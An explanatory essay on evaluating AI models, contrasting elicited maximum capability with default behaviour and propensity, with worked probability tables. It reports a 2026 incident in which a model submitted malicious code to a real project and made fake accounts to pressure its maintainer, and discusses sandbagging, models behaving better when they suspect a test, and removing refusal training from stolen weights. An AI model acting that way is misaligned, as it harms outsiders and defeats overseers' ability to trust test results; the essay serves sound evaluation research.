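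A fair comparison between machines and people sometimes requires limiting the machine. Some researchers put a simulated human retina in front of an image-recognition system to see whether its strange errors came from details too fine for people to see. That limit makes sense when the question is whether machines and people process images alike. But a developer worried about misuse has no reason to limit the model, because an attacker won't limit it either.

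If a developer wants to claim that its model outperforms human experts, the experts should have comparable tools and time and a good reason to try. If the model gets ten attempts at each question and volunteers answer once for a small fee, part of the model's lead may come from the volunteers' lack of effort. Comparisons can also underrate the model. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", the habit of judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what people can do.

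To compare two models, Harding and Sharadin recommend giving each the conditions that suit it best, since a prompt that helps one may hinder the other. They contrast this with HELM, a well-known set of evaluations whose designers used the same prompts for every model. Tailored prompts could make cheating easier, for example by including the answer, but Harding and Sharadin's definition excludes such cases because a model that repeats the answer from its prompt isn't attempting the task.

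### Elicitation step by step

A tester usually begins by checking the instructions and the marking. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a model may fail a question because the wording is ambiguous, because its output varies by chance, or because the marking software misreads its answer, so one wrong answer is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. Harding and Sharadin describe a coding test on which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, appeared to get worse after an update. Only the formatting of its code had changed, and the marking software could not handle the new format.

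Better prompts can help in at least two ways. Putting a few solved examples before the question can show the model which task to attempt, which in Harding and Sharadin's terms makes it more likely to try. Asking the model to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed when it does try.

The tester can then add tools. A model that can run a program and read the error messages has a better chance of finding a flaw than one that can only read the code. The tools arguably deserve some of the credit, as a calculator does in an arithmetic test. Harding and Sharadin usually treat scaffolding, the software around a model, as part of the test conditions, but they think that very complex scaffolding creates a new model. Who gets the credit hardly matters for a safety decision, because an attacker can add the tools too, but a published score should include a list of them.

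Many current models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Despite its name, the setting is closer to a time limit than to a student's motivation, because the user or tester chooses it. A low score on the lowest setting may mean only that the model reasoned too little. More reasoning costs more money and may not help with every task, so a tester looking for the best performance should try several settings and report which one produced the score.

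Repeated attempts can make a larger difference. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of finding the flaw in a program each time it tries. If the attempts are independent, it fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89.

This 89% is useful only to someone who can recognise a success. An attacker can run code meant to exploit a flaw and see whether it works. But if the model suggests ten explanations for a patient's symptoms and nobody can tell which is right, choosing one at random leaves the chance of success at 20%.

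| Use of the model | Chance of ending up with a right answer |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 20% |
| Ten independent attempts, with a perfect check | 89% |
| Ten independent attempts, with a check that wrongly accepts one wrong answer in ten | 69% |
| Ten attempts, with no check | 20% |
| Ten attempts and a perfect check, but half the tasks are impossible for the model | 50% |

In the third row, the user acts on the first answer that passes the check. The last row shows why a tester needs to know more than the average. If the model has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the others, its average is still 20%. With ten attempts at each task, it will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second. The five flaws the model found in 25 attempts could come from either pattern, and only further attempts at the same programs would show which.

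A failed attempt can also make later attempts less useful. A burglar who has a 20% chance of opening a safe gains little from a tenth attempt if the first failure sets off an alarm.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability as the probability that a model solves a task within a computing budget, which suits these calculations. It separates tasks that the model has practically no chance of solving from those it is likely enough to solve to count as reliable. If reliability requires an 80% success rate, this model falls short with one attempt and passes with ten checked ones. If it requires 95%, the model falls short either way. A tester who reports that a model "can" find such flaws therefore has to state the number of attempts and the success rate required.

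### Does further training reveal an ability or teach one?

The main objection to reporting a model's maximum is that the model may not have a fixed one. If a developer trains it for a month on 10,000 solved security problems and it then finds 45 of the 50 flaws, it may well have learned to find them during that month. Similarly, a student's improvement after private lessons does not mean that her earlier score was wrong.

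Harding and Sharadin accept part of this objection. They argue that further training produces a different model, so the new model's success is not direct evidence about the original. But if the extra training takes very little computing compared with the original training, they consider that success indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest using the amount of computing required to measure how hard an ability is to bring out.

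The amount of computing used in training is an imperfect guide to whether a model already had the knowledge being tested, because some things take very little training to teach. A model could learn a password from a few short examples, although no prompt could have elicited it beforehand. A tester should therefore check what the training examples contain. If they show only how to lay out an answer, and the later test covers different material, a higher score is probably due to knowledge the model already had. The tester could also train a much weaker model on the same examples. If the weaker model improves just as much, the examples are probably supplying the knowledge.

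One of Firestone's own cases shows how easily having an ability gets confused with being able to learn it. Many image-recognition networks classified a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant, because they relied on texture. Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the object, and those networks classified the cat by its shape. Firestone concludes that the networks could have used shape all along but that their earlier training had never required it. The experiment is better evidence that networks of this design can learn to use shape, because it required a new set of training pictures, whereas the infants who stared at floating objects did so without any training.

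Decisions about misuse should depend on how much an attacker could achieve. Someone who trains a stolen model to design a weapon doesn't care whether the training revealed an ability or created it. The tester's budget should therefore depend on what attackers could spend. Anthropic's early policy set a fixed elicitation budget of 1% of compute. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a requirement to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries, because it had found that specific methods could become outdated.

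A budget of this kind gives "maximum" a definite meaning, but the maximum differs between attackers because their budgets do. A criminal working alone might have a few thousand dollars for computing, and a government might have many millions. A useful report might state that a model found 12 of the 50 flaws on a budget of $1,000 and 31 on $100,000, and specify whether either result involved further training. Readers interested in the original model can then focus on the results obtained without further training.

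### Why failure gives only a lower bound

Even with a generous budget, a tester learns only the best performance that their methods produced. A model that fails a test may pass it later if someone writes better software for it. Because scaffolds and other methods keep improving, OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. It watches for new methods and reassesses its evaluations as needed.

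Chance adds to the uncertainty. If a model fails 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the usual 95% standard. That sounds safely low. But with a 3% chance each time, an attacker who could recognise a success and made 100 attempts would succeed at least once with probability

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.95.

To rule out that a patient attacker could succeed, a tester needs to make many more attempts than the attacker could. A model might also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's framework proposes either elicitation that overcomes this or a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored otherwise.

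Showing that a model is too weak to be dangerous requires an upper bound on its capability, which elicitation cannot provide. In an early policy, Anthropic tried to allow for this with a sixfold buffer between its models and a dangerous level of capability. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to show how large the buffer should be. *The Singapore Consensus* likewise concludes that current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

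The results can still make an upper limit more or less plausible. Suppose two models each solve 4% of a set of dangerous tasks, and testers then multiply the budget by ten twice. The first model's score rises to 5% and stays there, while the second's climbs to 11% and then 26%. The first model's developer has some reason to think it is near its limit, at least until someone invents a better tool. The second model is probably not near its limit, so its developer should prepare safeguards for a more capable model than tests have shown so far.

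## The case for reporting an AI model's default behaviour as well

Most people who use an AI model never see its best performance. They type a request in their own words, leave the settings alone and read the first answer. They see its default behaviour, which is what the model does under ordinary settings, without the special prompts, tools and training that testers use for elicitation.

The harm a model causes depends on what it does as well as what it can do. A model might be able to forge an invoice convincingly but hardly ever do it. Researchers use "propensity" to mean how often, under stated conditions, a model does something it is able to do. Developers who report only a model's maximum performance leave out its propensity.

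### Two models and one harmful task

Suppose testers put two models in situations where breaking into somebody else's server would help them finish a user's job. Model A succeeds in 90% of its attempts but attempts a break-in in only 2% of runs, where a run is one complete session. Model B succeeds in 60% of its attempts and makes one in 50% of runs. The share of runs that end in harm is

share of runs with an attempt × share of attempts that succeed,

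which is 0.02 × 0.90 = 1.8% for A and 0.50 × 0.60 = 30% for B. In 10,000 of these runs, A would break into 180 servers and B into 3,000. Someone who saw only the success rates would think A was the more dangerous model, although B does almost 17 times as much harm in ordinary use.

The order reverses if the models' weights are stolen. A thief with a model's weights can train away its reluctance, so that it attempts every break-in he asks for. He would then succeed 90% of the time with A and 60% with B, so A's developer has more reason than B's to spend money on guarding the weights.

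A person who misuses a model through an ordinary account can't retrain it but can keep trying. If the runs are independent, the chance that A breaks in at least once in 100 runs is 1 − 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 84%.

| Situation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary run | 1.8% | 30% |
| Ten runs by a persistent user | 17% | 97% |
| A hundred runs by a persistent user | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| One attempt by a thief who has removed the reluctance | 90% | 60% |

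A low propensity therefore protects well against accidents but does little to stop a determined person, unless the developer notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

The calculation has two weak points. If A attempts a break-in only when the server is badly protected, its 90% success rate applies to easy targets, and a thief who chose harder ones would succeed less often. The attempt rates also apply only to sessions in which a break-in would help. If one session in 1,000 meets that condition, A causes harm in 18 of every million sessions and B in 300. To predict harm, testers who design situations to tempt a model need to know how common those situations are.

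### Right once, right every time

A model's ordinary behaviour can differ from its best even when nobody is at risk. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variations.

The five best models got at least one answer right in every family when they had four chances. On a single try, they answered between 96% and 98% of questions correctly. But when Kelly and her co-authors required them to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, the average fell to 85.8%.

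Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower figure matters to a company that wants software to read thousands of forms without supervision, while a person who checks each answer can rely on the higher one.

These figures probably exaggerate how often users see a good model fail at something easy. The researchers kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so people who send only text should see fewer mistakes.

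Consistency on easy questions is also only one part of ordinary behaviour. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%. Yet Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the model solves extremely hard problems but is very poor at working out what the user wanted. He is a commentator summarising users' reactions and took no measurements, though users could easily have this complaint about a model with excellent scores.

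### Guessing when the answer is missing

A model that doesn't know a fact can decline to answer or make something up. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures how often models do each. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its test of factual knowledge, in which the instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. The company then calculates

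guessing rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions declined).

The bottom of the fraction is every question that the model did not get fully right. The company calls the result the "hallucination rate".

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) compares two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so readers can work out roughly what each model did from the published figures.

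| | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

Opus 5.5 answered the most questions correctly, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as Carbon. A lawyer who plans to check every answer might prefer Opus 5.5, while one who can't check should probably choose a Gemini model. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave a guessing rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

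Messick listed the tendency to guess among the sources of construct-irrelevant variance in ability tests. Two students who know the same algebra can get different scores because only one of them guesses, and that difference doesn't reflect their knowledge of algebra. In the AI test, the company also wants to measure the tendency to guess, so the variance it causes is relevant.

Artificial Analysis (2026) also announced that it would combine the two results in its Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, with accuracy on this test counting for 10% of the index and not guessing for 5%. On those two parts alone, Carbon would score 68, Argon would score 64, and Opus 5.5 would score 60. Opus 5.5 would overtake Carbon only if accuracy had more than about 84% of the combined weight. As with countries in PISA, the order depends on the weights, and publishing the two results separately lets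 readers choose their own.

However, the composite's name can mislead people. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's gains on an earlier version of the index partly to fewer hallucinations. Part of the rise in "intelligence" therefore came from a change in how the model behaves when it lacks an answer, which needn't mean it knows more.

Even the guessing rate is an imperfect measure of default behaviour. The test tells models to answer only if they are confident, which few users do, and without that instruction they might guess more. The test also doesn't allow web searches, which many products use to look up missing facts, and the rates for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from the highest reasoning setting. The rates are also hard to compare between models, because each covers only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, and those questions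 are harder for a better-informed model.

### An attack during a capability test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave the models open internet access and switched off some safety filters to find out what they could do. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took action against real people and organisations unconnected to the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs.

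In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving it. He refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data, so a score that recorded only whether the model retrieved it would have left out the malicious code and fake accounts, the most important part of what happened.

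In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) then investigated how the model's stated judgments related to its actions. They returned to the moment just before the model submitted the code. During a long task, software periodically replaces the full record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers added facts to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some runs they let the model continue, while another program simulated responses from the internet. In others they asked it directly about the attack.

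After about four added facts, on average, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But even with 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that the attack would cause harm. A developer who had tested only their answers to questions about right and wrong would have learned that they could recognise a harmful act, and might have wrongly assumed that they would avoid one. The gap between answers and behaviour depended partly on the question, and was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

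Lack of ability does not seem to explain the behaviour. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. It gave more bad reasons than less capable Anthropic models did, and every clearly invalid reason the researchers found supported carrying on. They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but they had no access to the training data and consider their evidence indirect.

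To see how common such attacks were, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs.

A low rate did not always reflect restraint. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, their written reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to open an email account. The other five models mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver the code, but a more capable model with the same tendencies might. To measure propensity, a tester therefore has to check that the model was able to do what it didn't do.

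These rates are also specific to the test conditions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports AISI's warning that the original conditions do not reflect how customers use Mythos 5. Nine runs in 43 is good evidence that the model will sometimes do this when it has a hard hacking task and an open internet connection, but it is not an estimate of how often a customer's session would end in an attack.

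### When the model suspects a test

People work harder when somebody is watching, as Klehe and Anderson's volunteers did. Similarly, a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test than it does for ordinary users.

The newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5 in AISI's 100 scenarios. But they also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 mentioned this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and his co-authors could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better detection of tests.

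A model's suspicion that it is being tested could hide a lot of misbehaviour. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 sessions. The model mentions a possible test in 960 and behaves well in all of them, but it misbehaves in ten of the other 40. The overall rate of misbehaviour is 1%, but the rate in sessions where it doesn't mention a test is 25%. If ordinary users' sessions rarely arouse suspicion, 25% may be closer to the rate they will see. It is still a shaky estimate, because it rests on only 40 sessions, which may be unusual in other ways, and because a model's written reasoning may not reveal every influence on its behaviour.

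Suspicion can also make behaviour look worse. A model that treats its surroundings as simulated may do things it would avoid if it treated them as real. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate might therefore overstate how often it would attack on the real internet.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model calls its surroundings simulated. During the July incident, Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated and attacked him, so a model that believes nothing is real can still do real harm. Good behaviour deserves less weight when a model suspects a test, because the suspicion may have caused it.

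Testers can reduce the problem by making their scenarios more realistic, or they can observe the model in real use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most concerning behaviour of an earlier Anthropic model appeared only during monitored use by the company's own staff, after a 24-hour review. Records of real use come too late to inform the first decision to deploy a model, but they can inform later ones if the developer starts with a small group of users and adds more in stages.

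### Where the comparison with people fails

Testers have much more control over a model than over a student. They can fix its prompt, tools and reasoning setting, then run it thousands of times from the same starting point. A student who took the same algebra test twice would remember some of the questions and be more bored the second time. AISI's researchers could return a model to the moment before an attack, change one paragraph and see how its behaviour changed. Psychologists can't do that with the girl who started clicking, so they have to infer the causes of her behaviour by comparing people.

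This control makes a model's propensity easier to define, as the frequency of a behaviour over runs under fixed conditions. It also means that a model has no single level of ordinary behaviour. A company may use the same model in a shopping assistant and an unsupervised coding agent, with different instructions and tools in each, and the developer can change the default with an update.

Explanations based on motivation carry over poorly from people to models, because researchers have not established that a model has anything equivalent to fatigue or personal stakes. A model's performance may fall during a long task for other reasons, such as reaching the limit on how much text it can handle, as Opus 4.8 often did in AISI's scenarios. A tester who says that a model "wasn't trying" should mean only that its output was not directed at the task, as in Harding and Sharadin's definition.

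Reliability and the correlation between effort and earnings also concern differences between people, whereas a propensity of 2% concerns differences between runs of one model. A school where 2% of students cheat can look for those students, but when a model does something harmful in 2% of runs, every user has the same model, so a developer who finds the cause may be able to fix it for all of them.

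### A report with both results

A developer could report Model A's results side by side. The figures here are invented, like the model.

| | Best performance | Default behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Refusal training removed | As released |
| Prompts | The best of 40 that testers tried | 500 requests in ordinary users' words |
| Tools | Web access and security software | Those in the product |
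| Reasoning setting | Highest | The product's default |
| Budget per run | $50 | $0.40 |
| Number of runs | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Attempts the task | 100% | 2% |
| Succeeds when it attempts | 90% | 90% |
| Completes the task | 90% | 1.8% |
| Mentions a possible test | 5% | 12% |

With 10,000 independent runs, the margin of error on the 1.8% is about ±0.3 percentage points. Rarer behaviour needs far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a model does something in fewer than one run in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs in which it never happens. Even then, a model that handles a million sessions daily could do it up to 100 times a day.

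Some testers already publish much of this detail. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists the number of questions and repeats for each test in the company's index, along with the scoring method and whether the model may use tools. One of these tests has models automate office work and gives no credit for a task if the model breaks a safety rule. That scoring is sensible for a buyer, but unless the tester reports rule-breaking separately, readers can't tell whether a model that scored zero was unable to do the work or broke a rule while doing it.

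The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls for evidence about both what models can do and what they tend to do. Developers can sign this voluntary code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The July 2025 version of its safety and security chapter applies to the models that pose the most serious risks. Signatories agree to elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as people who misuse it could, and to test it under the conditions in which they expect people to use it, with the same tools. They also agree to guard against models that deliberately underperform on tests. The code lists propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate and a lack of reliability, as sources of risk alongside capabilities.
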